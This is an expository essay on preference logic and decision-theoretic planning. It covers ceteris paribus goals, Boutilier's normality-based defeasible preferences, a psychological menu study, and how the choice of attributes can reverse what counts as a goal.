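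The normality reading is common outside preference logic. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, for instance, argued that sciences such as psychology need laws that hold only when other things are normal. Van Benthem and colleagues describe the equality reading as roughly a combination of normality readings, in which red is better under both normal and abnormal conditions. The equality reading is therefore more demanding, because the drinker must prefer red whatever the food.

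Within normal conditions, however, the normality reading can be stricter than the equality reading. In van Benthem and colleagues' version, every normal outcome with red wine must be at least as good as every normal outcome with white, even if the meals differ in other ways. If both good and mediocre desserts are normal, red wine with a mediocre dessert must be at least as good as white wine with a good one. The equality reading would leave that pair unranked if dessert were among the things held equal.

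This version also requires a finite list of normal conditions, which van Benthem and colleagues leave to whoever builds the model. They suggest ranking worlds by how normal they are if there are infinitely many conditions or nobody knows them all.

Boutilier (1994), in *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation*, had built a logic with such a ranking. It orders possible worlds in two separate ways, by how desirable they are and by how normal they are. "Ideally B, given A" means that B is true in all of the most desirable worlds where A is true, and "Normally B, given A" means that B is true in all of the most normal ones. To find its goals, an agent takes the facts it knows, adds whatever is normally true given those facts, and looks for the most desirable worlds that fit the result.

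Boutilier's example is a cloudy day. The best outcome is that it stays dry and the agent carries no umbrella, so an agent that considered only desirability would leave the umbrella at home. But it normally rains when it is cloudy, so the agent first concludes that it will rain, and then finds that the best rainy outcomes are those where it has an umbrella.

Preferences of this kind are defeasible, meaning that more specific information can override them without contradiction. A company can prefer to deliver parts within 24 hours, prefer not to if the customer's account is overdue, and prefer to deliver after all if the customer is important enough. On the equality reading, the first preference would be false if the second were true.

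Boutilier also pointed out that people build their expectations into the preferences they state. Someone says "I want my umbrella if it's raining", although they would most like to drive to work when it rains, and then they wouldn't want the umbrella. They leave out the condition "if I'm walking" because they usually can't drive. A listener who doesn't know this will misunderstand the preference.

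Boutilier contrasted this account with that of Doyle and Wellman, whose condition he called "very strong, and probably rarely applicable". They required that achieving a goal improve matters whatever the other circumstances are, provided they are held fixed, while Boutilier required this only when all else is normal. His reading therefore gives an agent no guarantee in unusual situations, such as when someone has poisoned the wine.

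### What to assume about everything unmentioned

Because any preference might have exceptions, a defeasible logic can leave an agent unable to act. In another of Boutilier's examples, an agent should paint a part if it is blemished. To paint it, the agent must move some equipment to one of three places. Nobody has stated a preference about the equipment. For each place, the instructions leave open the possibility that painting is undesirable when the equipment is there, so the agent can't show that any of the moves is acceptable.

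Boutilier solved this problem by assuming that every world is as desirable as the stated preferences allow. The method comes from System Z, Judea Pearl's scheme for reasoning with rules that have exceptions. Under this assumption, all outcomes in which the agent paints the blemished part are equally good, so the agent can put the equipment anywhere. Boutilier argued that any other assumption would restrict the agent without justification.

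The assumption turns incomparable outcomes into equally good ones. That is reasonable for the equipment if its position doesn't matter, but not for a vase that the owner forgot to mention. Boutilier also noted that if an agent has two independent preferences and violates one, the method no longer guarantees that the agent prefers outcomes that satisfy the other. For example, a robot that should bring coffee and keep the vase intact might break the vase and then treat coffee and no coffee as equally acceptable.

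### A test with restaurant menus

Examples show that each reading suits some remarks, but not which reading best fits people's preferences in general. Da Silva Neves and Kaci, in *A Psychological Study of Comparative Non-monotonic Preferences Semantics*, reported in 2009 what they described as the first empirical comparison of four readings. For the preference "fish is better than meat", these were:

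- **Ceteris paribus:** a fish menu is better than a meat menu if the two are otherwise the same.
- **Strong:** every fish menu is better than every meat menu.
- **Optimistic:** at least one fish menu is better than every meat menu.
- **Pessimistic:** at least one meat menu is worse than every fish menu.

The optimistic reading is close to Boutilier's, which also compares the best outcomes on each side, but the experiment did not include a ranking by normality.

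The participants were 30 first-year psychology students in Toulouse with no training in logic. They imagined composing a meal in a restaurant and ranked eight menus, one for each combination of fish or meat, white or red wine, and ice cream or cake. They then compared all 28 pairs of menus and three pairs of single items, such as red and white wine. The researchers discarded answers of "equally preferred" and "incomparable".

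The researchers used each person's answers to work out which of 18 general preferences that person held. Some were simple, such as "fish is better than meat", and others were specific to a context, such as "with red wine, fish is better than meat". Each person held between three and seven. They then used each reading to turn these preferences back into a ranking of the menus, and measured how many places it was from the person's own ranking.

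| Reading | Inconsistent preferences | Mean distance, favourite menu | Mean distance, whole ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceteris paribus | 36.6% | 1.50 | 2.44 |
| Strong | 10% | 0.83 | 2.46 |
| Pessimistic | 0% | 0.62 | 2.54 |
| Optimistic | 0% | 0.55 | 2.53 |

On the ceteris paribus reading, no ranking could satisfy the general preferences of more than a third of the participants. This reading also did worst at placing people's favourite menus, and the difference from the strong reading was statistically significant. Da Silva Neves and Kaci concluded that the optimistic and pessimistic readings were psychologically more plausible, but added that this need not hold for every person in every situation.

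The whole rankings don't support that conclusion. On these, the ceteris paribus reading had the smallest mean distance, though the four figures are close and cover only 19 people. The researchers reported only one significant difference on this measure, which favoured the strong reading over the pessimistic one.

The inconsistency figures are also hard to reconcile with the definitions. The strong reading compares every fish menu with every meat menu, and the ceteris paribus reading compares only some of those pairs, so any ranking that satisfies a set of preferences on the strong reading also satisfies them on the ceteris paribus reading. If the researchers tested the same preferences on both, the ceteris paribus reading could not have failed for more people, yet it failed for about 11 and the strong reading for three. The paper does not explain this, so the 36.6% is weak evidence against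 the ceteris paribus reading.

The design has other limits. The ceteris paribus reading leaves many pairs of menus unranked, so the researchers needed an extra rule to rank them, and the distances measure that rule as well as the reading. The researchers also discarded the "incomparable" answers, which removed the cases in which a participant might have agreed that two menus had no ranking. Apart from the three comparisons of single items, the participants never stated a general preference, so the study shows little about what people mean when they do. A more direct test would ask people to state a general preference and then say which pairs of meals it ranks.

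## Goals as preferences: Wellman and Doyle's definition

In 1991 Wellman and Doyle used the equality reading to define what it means for a planning program to have a goal. By their definition, X is a goal if every outcome with X is at least as good as the otherwise identical outcome without X. With this definition, one can work out exactly which choices a set of goals supports, and there are very few.

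### Why planners needed decision theory

Decision theory represents what a person wants with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. When a plan could lead to several outcomes, its expected utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by their probabilities. A rational agent chooses the plan with the highest expected utility.

Most planning researchers used goals instead. In *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, Haddawy and Hanks (1998) reviewed the AI Planning Systems conferences of 1992, 1994 and 1996 and found 67 papers that presented a planning algorithm and made clear what counted as success. In 55 of them, a plan succeeded if it made the goal true, and all successful plans were equally good.

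Choosing the plan most likely to achieve a goal works only for a person who cares about nothing except the goal. Haddawy and Hanks showed in 1990 that this method is guaranteed to maximise expected utility only if the utility function has two levels, a high one for every outcome that meets the goal and a low one for every other outcome. Suppose one plan gets coffee to the desk with 95% probability but breaks the vase, and another gets it there with 90% probability and leaves the vase intact. A planner that maximises the probability of coffee will choose the first.

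Designers often added heuristic scores to handle such cases. But Wellman and Doyle (1992) pointed out in *Modular Utility Representation for Decision-Theoretic Planning* that designers could not judge from a formula's success on one problem whether it suited another.

Replacing goals with a utility function also has drawbacks. The function needs a value for every outcome, and the planner loses the help that goals give in finding plans. If the goal is coffee on the desk, the planner can look for actions that put coffee there, then for actions that make those possible, and so on back to the present situation. As Haddawy and Hanks point out, a function that only compares complete outcomes gives no such guidance, so the planner has to construct whole plans and compare them. Wellman and Doyle therefore kept goals but defined them in terms of preferences, so that designers could check whether a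 planner's choices agreed with what a person wanted.

### Goal and residual

The definition starts from a set of outcomes and a complete ranking of them. A framing describes each outcome by its values on a list of attributes, and no two outcomes can have the same description. A framing is exact if every combination of values describes a possible outcome. For example, a framing with coffee, vase and window as its attributes is exact if all eight combinations can occur.

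To test whether X is a goal, we need a framing in which one attribute has only the values X and not-X. The rest of the description is the residual. It can contain many attributes, but the definition treats them as one. If (X, r) is the outcome with X and residual r, then:

X is a goal if and only if (X, r) ≽ (¬X, r) for every r for which both outcomes are possible.

When X is "coffee on the desk", there are four residuals, because the vase is either intact or broken and the window is either open or shut. Coffee is a goal if having it is at least as good as going without it in all four cases. The person can therefore be indifferent to coffee in some cases, but can't prefer to go without it in any. Suppose the person usually enjoys coffee but is too upset to care about it when the vase is broken. Coffee is still a goal, because the two cases with a broken vase are ties. But if the smell gives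 the person a headache when the window is shut, going without coffee is better in those two cases, so coffee is not a goal, however much the person enjoys it with the window open.

Because ties count, "coffee" and "no coffee" are both goals for someone who never cares about coffee. To exclude this case, Wellman and Doyle define a strict goal as a goal whose opposite is not a goal. A strict goal must be strictly better than its opposite for at least one residual. One is enough, so coffee is a strict goal for someone who enjoys it only when the vase is intact and the window is open, and is indifferent otherwise. Knowing only that coffee is a strict goal is therefore not enough to infer that coffee would improve the present situation.

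The usual definition of preferential independence is slightly stricter, because it requires a person who is indifferent about coffee in one case to be indifferent in all of them.

### The proof of the three grades

Requiring the residual to be the same avoids the problem with the strong interpretation, on which every outcome with X is at least as good as every outcome without it. That interpretation leaves only three grades of outcome, as the example of pay and hours showed. Doyle and colleagues also prove that, under this interpretation, a job that is better in one respect and worse in none may still rank no higher.

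Suppose a person wants high pay, short hours and a short commute, and compares three jobs:

| Job | Pay | Hours | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | high | short | long |
| B | high | long | long |
| C | low | long | short |

On the strong interpretation, job A is at least as good as B because A has short hours, B is at least as good as C because B has high pay, and C is at least as good as A because C has a short commute. These comparisons form a circle, so by transitivity all three jobs are equally good. A is therefore no better than B, even though the two have the same pay and commute and A has shorter hours.

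The result holds for any number of wishes, provided that for every two wishes, some job meets the first but not the second. Wellman and Doyle's definition avoids the circle. Under it, A is at least as good as B because they differ only in hours, and C is incomparable with both.

### Replacing the residual with an equivalence

Wellman and Doyle's definition compares X only with not-X and requires a list of attributes. Later in 1991 Doyle and colleagues extended it to any two propositions, holding constant the letters that do not affect whether either is true. In 1994 Doyle and Wellman replaced this rule about letters with what they call a contextual equivalence. For each set of propositions, this specifies which outcomes count as the same in other respects. Each outcome must count as the same as itself. If A counts as the same as B, then B must count as the same as A, and if B also counts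 as the same as C, then so must A. The new definition is:

p is at least as good as q if and only if A ≽ B whenever A satisfies p but not q, B satisfies q but not p, and A and B count as the same in other respects.

X is then a goal if it is at least as good as not-X. Wellman and Doyle's original definition counts outcomes as the same when their residuals match, but a designer can choose another rule. For example, a designer comparing round and square tables could count all tables in the same €50 price band as the same.

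The equivalence can also depend on which propositions are being compared. A comparison of oak and pine, for example, could use narrower price bands. Because what counts as "the rest" can differ from one comparison to the next, general preferences need not be transitive, even though the ranking of single outcomes is.

The designer has to choose the equivalence, as with van Benthem and colleagues' list. An equivalence that is too coarse brings back the strong interpretation, while one that is too fine leaves nothing to compare.

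### What a set of goals implies

With several goals in one framing, the residual is whatever none of them covers. Wellman and Doyle derive an order in which outcome A is at least as good as outcome B when two conditions hold:

1. A and B have the same residual.
2. A meets every goal that B meets.

The order follows from comparing outcomes that differ in one goal at a time. Suppose the goals are coffee and an intact vase, and the window is shut. Coffee with a broken vase is at least as good as no coffee with a broken vase, because only the coffee differs. Coffee with an intact vase is at least as good as coffee with a broken vase, because only the vase differs. By transitivity, meeting both goals is at least as good as meeting neither. These steps never change whether the window is open or shut, so they don't connect outcomes that differ in this respect. The outcomes therefore form separate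 groups, one for each residual.

Wellman and Doyle prove that, when the framing is exact, this order contains everything that follows from the goals. A is at least as good as B in the order if and only if it is at least as good in every complete ranking that fits the goals. If the order leaves A and B unranked, one complete ranking that fits the goals puts A strictly above B and another does the reverse.

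When the framing is not exact, even obvious conclusions need an extra assumption. Suppose only two jobs are available, one with high pay and short hours, the other with low pay and long hours. They differ in both respects, so neither the preference for high pay nor the preference for short hours compares them directly, and the intermediate jobs that would link them do not exist. Doyle and Wellman describe the same difficulty and suggest including enough alternatives, "real or fictitious", to complete the chain. The 1991 order does rank the first job higher, but this assumes that the person would hold the same preferences about the missing jobs.

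The order also applies to plans. If the planner knows the situation and what each action will do, each plan leads to one outcome. One plan is then at least as good as another if it achieves every goal the other achieves and produces the same residual.

Suppose a robot's goals are coffee and an intact vase, and the framing also records money spent and minutes away. The robot can use the kitchen machine, which takes five minutes, go to a café, which takes twenty minutes and costs €4, or stay where it is. All three plans keep the vase intact, but their residuals differ, so the goals don't rank any of the plans, not even fetching coffee above doing nothing. Adding goals of saving money and saving time would not help, because staying put meets both and fetching coffee does not.

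When the effects of actions are uncertain, a plan can lead to several outcomes, each with some probability. Wellman and Doyle then compare plans by stochastic dominance. One plan is better than another if, for every level of utility, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and more likely to reach it for at least one level.

### How few pairs the goals rank

An exact framing with n yes-or-no attributes has 2ⁿ outcomes, which form 2ⁿ⁻¹(2ⁿ − 1) pairs. A single goal ranks one pair for each setting of the other n − 1 attributes, so it ranks 2ⁿ⁻¹ pairs, or 1 in every 2ⁿ − 1.

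Suppose there are m goals and A meets every goal that B meets. For each goal, either both outcomes meet it, neither does, or only A does. That gives 3ᵐ combinations, and A and B are identical in 2ᵐ of them. The residual must be the same for both outcomes and can take 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ values, so there are 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ(3ᵐ − 2ᵐ) ranked pairs.

| Attributes | Goals | Pairs of outcomes | Pairs ranked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
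| 3 | 1 | 28 | 4 | 14% |
| 3 | 3 | 28 | 19 | 68% |
| 10 | 1 | 523,776 | 512 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 3 | 523,776 | 2,432 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 10 | 523,776 | 58,025 | 11% |
| 20 | 20 | about 550 billion | about 3.5 billion | 0.6% |

One goal among ten attributes ranks few pairs of outcomes because it ranks two outcomes only if they differ in that attribute alone, and two outcomes chosen at random differ in about five. More goals rank more pairs, but even when every attribute is a goal, one outcome must match or beat the other on all of them. This becomes rarer as the number of attributes grows.

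These figures also count ties as ranked. A single strict goal among ten attributes ranks 512 pairs, but the definition only guarantees a strict preference in at least one of them, and it doesn't identify which.

An agent never chooses among all possible outcomes, so the goals may rank a different share of its actual options. That share will be higher if the available plans differ only in the goals they achieve. But plans usually also differ in the time, money or materials they use. If the framing records these and they are not goals, the share may be zero.

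Some planners filled the gaps by giving each goal a fixed number of points, which ranks every pair of outcomes. This is consistent with Wellman and Doyle's definition because achieving another goal never lowers the total. But Wellman and Doyle objected that it implies far more about a person's preferences than stating goals normally does. For example, if getting coffee is worth ten points and keeping the vase intact is worth five, the robot should break the vase to get coffee. If the designer swaps the numbers, it should not, even though the two goals are the same.

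### Why splitting a goal can fail

Many planners break a goal into smaller ones. To achieve "p and q", they pursue p and q separately, and to achieve "p or q", they pursue one of them. Wellman and Doyle found that p and q need not be goals themselves, even when "p and q" or "p or q" is a goal.

Doyle and colleagues give a counterexample with four outcomes, which we can read as bookings for a trip. From best to worst, they are:

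1. a flight and a hotel room
2. neither
3. a flight only
4. a hotel room only

"A flight and a hotel room" is a goal, because having both is better than every alternative. Neither "a flight" nor "a hotel room" is a goal on its own, because someone who lacks one would rather not have the other. A planner that treats them as separate goals might book the room first, find that the flights have sold out, and end up with the worst possible outcome despite achieving one of its two goals.

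A goal that joins two conditions with "or" can also include a condition that is not a goal by itself. Suppose a traveller needs a train ticket or a plane ticket and doesn't mind which. Having both wastes money but is better than having neither. "A train ticket or a plane ticket" is then a goal, but "a plane ticket" is not, because it makes things worse for someone who already has a train ticket. A planner that treats the plane ticket as a separate goal may buy one even after a colleague has supplied a train ticket.

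Combining goals is safer than splitting them. Doyle and colleagues prove that if p and q are goals and their truth depends on different letters, "p or q" is also a goal. "p and q" is a goal too if p and q are each a plain list of facts.

Doyle and Wellman accept that planners can usefully split goals. They note that someone looking for the tallest, smartest Patagonians could sensibly start with the tallest and the smartest. But a planner that splits goals without checking them may act against the preferences it is supposed to serve, or adopt new preferences that nobody stated.

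Haddawy and Hanks handle the problem by treating interdependent parts as components of a single goal. For example, if a truck must be fuelled and loaded by 7 a.m., and either one is useless without the other, the two form one goal. Goals that conflict only in practice can still be separate. Someone may want a truck to be clean and at the depot by noon, when the only road is muddy. There may be no plan that achieves both, but these can be separate goals because the value of a clean truck doesn't depend on where it is. A designer who follows this method has to know which parts depend on each other before writing down the goals.

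### Goals as approximations

Wellman and Doyle concluded that their results establish "the inadequacy of goals as the sole basis for rational action", but they defended goals as useful approximations to preferences. A goal fixes some attributes, which leaves the planner fewer to weigh, and gives the search a direction. It also lets the planner stop once it finds a plan that works, without comparing that plan with all the others.

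PYRRHUS, a later planner by Williamson and Hanks, provided some evidence that goals help search. It looks for the best plan, taking lateness and resource use into account. Haddawy and Hanks describe tests based on 13 cargo-delivery problems. Search rules that the researchers had written for finding any plan that met the goal also sped up the search for the best plan, generally by more than they had sped up the original task. The rules led quickly to a good plan, which allowed PYRRHUS to reject worse ones before completing them. But PYRRHUS relied on a utility function to determine which plan was best, so the tests don't support using goals in place of preferences.

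How well goals approximate preferences depends on the residual. A planner that considers only its goals treats all successful plans as equally good. This does little harm if the plans have similar residuals or if the person hardly cares about the differences. But the differences can matter a great deal on an errand through a house full of breakable things, and Wellman and Doyle's definition provides no measure of how much a planner loses by ignoring them.

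Haddawy and Hanks proposed in 1990 to limit how much utility can vary among outcomes that meet a goal, and among those that don't. Suppose outcomes with coffee are worth between 70 and 100, and outcomes without it between 0 and 20. A plan with a 90% chance of coffee is then worth at least 0.9 × 70 = 63. A plan with a 40% chance is worth at most 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 20 = 52, so the first is better whatever else the two plans do. If the second plan had an 80% chance, it could be worth as much as 84, and the bounds would not show which plan is better.

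Wellman and Doyle objected that when a person has several goals, variation in other respects can push outcomes past any fixed bounds. The argument about pay and hours applies here. Such bounds are useful only if every outcome with coffee is better than every outcome without it. If every outcome with an intact vase were also better than every outcome with a broken one, coffee with a broken vase would be both better and worse than no coffee with an intact vase. So at most one of two independent goals can have useful bounds.

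In their 1998 model, Haddawy and Hanks avoid this by giving each goal its own utility function and weight. In the simplest version, the total utility is a weighted sum:

U = k₁U₁ + … + kₘUₘ + kᵣUᵣ

Here U₁ to Uₘ measure how well the outcome satisfies each goal, and Uᵣ covers resources such as time, fuel and money. The designer can then bound each part separately and give credit for partial success.

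In one of Wellman and Doyle's examples, the goal is to stack block A on block B and block B on block C by a deadline. Having only B on C is worth half as much as the full stack, and having B anywhere else is worth nothing. Suppose one plan has probability α of putting B on C by the deadline and keeping it there. That plan is worth at least 0.5α. Suppose a second plan has a 90% chance of leaving B off C until only a tenth of the goal's value remains to be gained. It is worth at most 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19. The first plan is therefore better for this goal whenever α is above 0.38, and the planner can establish this before filling in the remaining steps of either plan.

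Unlike Wellman and Doyle's order, this model can rank plans with different residuals. In an example about delivering tomatoes, the delivery goal has a weight of 1 and fuel a weight of 0.02, each scored from 0 to 1. A plan that scores more than 0.02 higher on delivery is therefore better however much fuel it uses. The designer must supply the weights, and the person's preferences must satisfy a stronger form of independence, which applies to gambles as well as to outcomes that are certain.

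Doyle and Wellman regarded the two approaches as complementary, since theirs provides weaker information but doesn't require a particular form of utility function. Their residual contains everything in the framing that the goals leave out, and the person may have any preferences about it. Haddawy and Hanks instead assume that the goals and the listed resources cover everything the person cares about. If a framing includes the vase but no goal mentions it, Wellman and Doyle's order leaves a plan that breaks the vase incomparable with one that doesn't. In Haddawy and Hanks's model, if the designer leaves the vase off the list of resources, breaking it doesn't change a plan's value.

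## How the choice of attributes changes what counts as a goal

A designer who leaves the vase off the list of attributes loses information and may get the wrong goals as a result. Wellman and Doyle found that goals can change even when a new list loses no information. X can be a goal in one framing while not-X is a goal in another that distinguishes exactly the same outcomes. This happens because the framing determines which outcomes share a residual, and the definition of a goal compares only those outcomes.

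### Raincoats, rain and fleas

Wellman and Doyle's example uses three statements that can be true or false independently: "I am wearing a raincoat", "I am out in the rain" and "My dog has no fleas". All else being equal, the person prefers their dog to have no fleas and prefers not to be out in the rain. They prefer to wear a raincoat when they are out in the rain and not to wear one otherwise.

If the three statements are the attributes, the framing is exact and the goals are the ones we would expect. Staying out of the rain and having a dog without fleas are both goals. Neither wearing a raincoat nor going without one is a goal, because wearing one is better in the rain and worse out of it.

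Wellman and Doyle then drop "I am out in the rain" and put two attributes in its place. Leaving out the fleas, which stay as they were, the outcomes now look like this:

| Outcome | Raincoat | Raincoat and not in the rain | No raincoat and not in the rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the rain with a raincoat | yes | no | no |
| In the rain without one | no | no | no |
| Out of the rain with a raincoat | yes | yes | no |
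| Out of the rain without one | no | no | yes |

The new list still distinguishes all the outcomes, and none of its attributes can always be worked out from the others. But the raincoat can now vary on its own only in the rain. Out of the rain, taking it off also changes the last two columns, so the definition never compares the outcomes with and without it. In the remaining comparisons, wearing the raincoat is always better, so it is a strict goal.

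The same method can also produce the opposite goal. If the two new attributes use "in the rain" instead of "not in the rain", whether someone wears a raincoat can vary on its own only out of the rain, and not wearing one becomes the strict goal.

### A window and a heater

The attributes in that example look contrived, but everyday ones can have the same effect. Consider a room with a window and a heater. Let w be 1 if the window is open and 0 if it is shut, and let h be 1 if the heater is on and 0 if it is off. The heater warms the room by one step and the open window cools it by one, so the temperature is t = h − w, where 0 is comfortable. The person gains 2 from fresh air, loses 3 if the room is too warm or too cold, and pays 1 for heating:

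U = 2w − 3|t| − h

| Window | Heater | Temperature | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| shut | off | comfortable | 0 |
| shut | on | too warm | −4 |
| open | off | too cold | −1 |
| open | on | comfortable | 1 |

We can describe these four outcomes by the window and one other attribute. The obvious choices are the heater and the temperature. A third choice is the heating status, which is "heater off", "heating a closed room" or "heating an open room". An energy meter might well record these as "off", "normal" and "wasteful".

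| Held fixed | Outcomes that differ only in the window | Strict goal |
|---|---|---|
| Heater | off: open −1, shut 0; on: open 1, shut −4 | neither |
| Temperature | comfortable: open 1, shut 0 | window open |
| Heating status | heater off: open −1, shut 0 | window shut |

If the heater is held fixed, opening the window makes things worse when the heater is off and better when it is on. If the temperature is held fixed, only the two comfortable outcomes can be compared, because the room is too warm only when the window is shut and too cold only when it is open. Of these two, the one with the open window is better. If the heating status is held fixed, only the two outcomes with the heater off can be compared, and the one with the shut window is better.

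Each of these descriptions is complete, because anyone who knows whether the window is open can work out the heater, the temperature and the heating status from any one of the three. The problem therefore differs from the poisoned wine, where a longer list of attributes would have helped.

Someone who says "I like the window open, all else being equal" probably means that they like it open as long as the room is no colder. A program that describes the room by its window and heater will instead record that an open window is better whether the heater is on or off, because a general preference has to hold at every level of the other attributes. If the program then opens the window without changing the heater, utility falls from 0 to −1, even though the person's remark was true.

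### Why almost any goal can be reversed

Wellman and Doyle's Proposition 2 generalises these examples. Suppose there is a framing in which neither X nor not-X is a strict goal. Then either X makes no difference in any framing, or X is a strict goal in one framing and not-X is a strict goal in another. They give no proof, but there is a short one for exact framings.

If neither X nor not-X is a goal at all, then X is strictly better than not-X for some residual r₁ and strictly worse for some residual r₂. X becomes a strict goal if the two outcomes with residual r₁ still share it and every other outcome gets a residual of its own, such as a serial number, because X is better in the only pair left to compare. Doing the same with r₂ makes not-X a strict goal. The heating status works this way, giving the two outcomes with the heater off the same label and the other two separate labels.

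The remaining possibility is that X and not-X are both goals because the person is indifferent between them for every residual. Suppose someone likes coffee and does not care whether their shoelaces are brown or black. A framing can give "brown laces and coffee" the same residual as "black laces and no coffee", and give every other outcome a residual of its own. Brown laces are then a strict goal, because those two outcomes are the only ones compared and the person prefers the one with coffee. Pairing "black laces and coffee" with "brown laces and no coffee" instead makes black laces a strict goal. Framings like these are always available unless the person finds all outcomes equally good.

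The first framing must be exact, although the proposition mentions only "some framing". If every outcome has its own residual, neither X nor not-X is a strict goal, because there is nothing to compare. Even then, every outcome with X might be better than every outcome without it, in which case no framing could make not-X a strict goal.

The same construction gives a more general result than Proposition 2. Whenever some outcome without X is strictly better than some outcome with X, a framing can pair those two and make not-X a strict goal. X avoids this only if every outcome with X is at least as good as every outcome without it. But that is the strong interpretation, which "all else being equal" was meant to replace.

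A goal in one exact framing may not be a goal in another, although Wellman and Doyle wrote that it is a goal in all framings. Their argument works for framings that only split the residuals of the exact framing more finely, but other framings pair outcomes differently. For example, a person may want coffee and an intact vase, and care more about the vase. If the attributes are coffee and the vase, coffee is a goal. If the vase is replaced with the attribute "coffee and an intact vase, or neither", the framing is still exact, because both values of the new attribute can occur with or without coffee. But coffee with a broken vase now has the same residual as no coffee with an intact vase. The person prefers the second outcome, so coffee is no longer a goal.

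### Combinations that cannot occur

With the window and the temperature as attributes, there are six combinations but only four outcomes, because the window is never open when the room is too warm or shut when it is too cold. Without those two combinations, the comparisons that might have counted against opening the window cannot be made.

Outcomes can also go unranked when some combinations of attributes are missing, as happened when the only jobs available differed in both pay and hours. In Doyle and Wellman's example, the only short person in a group of five is also the only fat one. Everyone else is both taller and thinner, so preferences for taller people and for thinner people, all else being equal, do not rank this person below anyone.

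A modeller could fill such gaps by inventing the missing outcomes. In their 1992 paper, Wellman and Doyle assume that every combination exists, and say that one can safely ensure this by "padding the outcome space" and extending the preferences consistently. Somebody then has to judge outcomes that never happen, and those judgements can determine what counts as a goal. If the person would rather have the window shut in a room that is already too cold, adding that combination means that opening the window is no longer a goal when the temperature is held fixed.

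Some gaps are easier to fill than others. An open window in an overheated room is easy to imagine, since it happens on hot days. An open window while the heater is "heating a closed room" is a contradiction, so nobody can have a preference about it. The missing combinations in the raincoat example are also contradictions. This is a reason to prefer temperature to heating status as an attribute. But this reason doesn't rule out every odd framing, because "coffee and an intact vase, or neither" leaves no gaps.

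### Restricting the situations considered

Goals can also change when the attributes stay the same but the agent considers fewer outcomes. Doyle and colleagues introduced restrictions to exclude outcomes that an agent's knowledge or design rules out, since there is little point in asking for preferences about them. For example, if we consider only outcomes in which the person is out in the rain, wearing a raincoat becomes a goal.

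They prove that such reversals are always possible. If p is not at least as good as q, all else being equal, then q is strictly better than p under some restriction. In that case, there must be two outcomes, alike in other respects, where the one with q is strictly better than the one with p. Restricting attention to those two outcomes leaves no other comparison. So if neither X nor not-X is a goal, one restriction makes X a strict goal and another makes not-X a strict goal.

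A restriction can only remove comparisons, whereas a new framing can also create them. If X is at least as good as not-X in every comparison, it remains so when some are removed, so a goal survives every restriction, as Doyle and Wellman also show. The goal may stop being strict, however, if the restriction removes the only pairs in which X was strictly better. Opening the window became a goal because of a comparison between an open window with the heater on and a shut one with the heater off. No restriction produces that comparison as long as the heater is held fixed.

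A designer can easily impose a restriction by accident. Suppose the designer studies the room in winter, when the heater is always on. The open window is better in every situation the designer sees, so the designer correctly records "window open" as a goal. In spring the heater is off and the closed window is better, so the goal is wrong even though the person's preferences have not changed.

### Three repairs

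Wellman and Doyle suggest three ways to deal with a preference that depends on other attributes. A designer can build the qualification into the goal, state the goal conditionally, or look for more fundamental attributes.

A qualified goal for the raincoat is "I am not out in the rain, or I am wearing a raincoat". It fails only when I am out in the rain without a raincoat. The corresponding goal for the room is "the heater is off, or the window is open". It fails only when the heater is on and the window is closed, which is the worst of the four outcomes, so no framing can reverse the goal. But the goal is this robust only because it rules out so little. An agent can meet it by opening the window with the heater off, which is worse than doing nothing, just as someone can meet the raincoat goal by wearing a raincoat in bed.

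Conditional goals are more informative. For the room, they would be "if the heater is on, the window should be open", "if the heater is off, the window should be shut", "if the window is open, the heater should be on" and "if the window is shut, the heater should be off". These four statements agree with the utilities, but they don't rank the two best outcomes, an open window with the heater on (1) and a shut window with the heater off (0). Those outcomes differ in both attributes, and each statement compares outcomes that differ in only one. When the temperature was held fixed, the definition compared only this pair.

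The designer also has to know which conditions matter. "In the rain, a raincoat is better" has exceptions too, such as warm rain during a race. If a preference could depend on ten other yes-or-no attributes, it might change direction under any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of their values.

Shoham (2013), in *Conditional Utility, Utility Independence, and Utility Networks*, points out that a condition can concern either the world or the person. For example, the value of beef to a diner can be conditional on the starter being salmon mousse, which is a fact about the meal, or on the diner being a vegetarian, which is a fact about the diner's preferences. The same ambiguity arises when a program observes someone shutting a window. The person may have shut it because the heater was off, or because they dislike draughts whether or not the heater is on, and the two explanations support different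 conditional goals.

### More fundamental attributes

The most ambitious repair is to find out why the preference varies and then change the attributes. Keeney (1981) recommends this in *Analysis of Preference Dependencies among Objectives*, either by splitting the attributes into components or by replacing them with others that depend less on each other. People wear raincoats to stay dry, so Wellman and Doyle propose the goal "I am dry". This goal explains why a raincoat is welcome in the rain, but not why it is unwelcome at other times. Explaining that would take a further attribute, such as freedom of movement.

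In the room, the value of opening the window depends on the heater because both affect the temperature. The utility formula suggests three more basic attributes: fresh air, a comfortable temperature and no heating cost. Each adds a fixed amount to the total, so having it is better whatever the other two are.

Any two of these attributes determine the third. If the room has fresh air and is comfortable, the heater must be on. No two of the four outcomes therefore differ in only one attribute, so the definition cannot be applied. The person could add imaginary outcomes, such as fresh air in a comfortable room without heating, as on a mild day. All three attributes would then be strict goals, but these goals would imply only that heating a closed room, which meets none of them, is worse than the other three outcomes. Each of those meets two goals, and choosing among them requires knowing how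 much each goal matters to the person.

More fundamental attributes always exist in a mathematical sense. Shoham shows that any utility function can be rebuilt from yes-or-no "factors", each of which adds a fixed amount when it is present. In one example, being healthy but poor is worth 2, wealthy but ill is worth 1, and neither is worth 0. Being both healthy and wealthy is worth 5, although the separate values add up to only 3. A third factor, "healthy and wealthy", adds the missing 2.

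The number of factors can range from logarithmic to linear in the number of outcomes. For twenty yes-or-no attributes, that is between about twenty and about a million factors. Shoham did not know whether the factors would generally correspond to anything intuitive, and suggested that people could reason about groups of them, such as "having money".

The factors aren't unique, either. If we add 4 to each utility in the room, which doesn't affect any choice, at least two sets of factors give the right totals:

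| Window, heater | Utility + 4 | Fresh air 2, comfort 3, heater off 1 | Not heating a closed room 3, comfort 1, window open with heater on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| shut, off | 4 | 3 + 1 | 3 + 1 |
| shut, on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| open, off | 3 | 2 + 1 | 3 |
| open, on | 5 | 2 + 3 | 3 + 1 + 1 |

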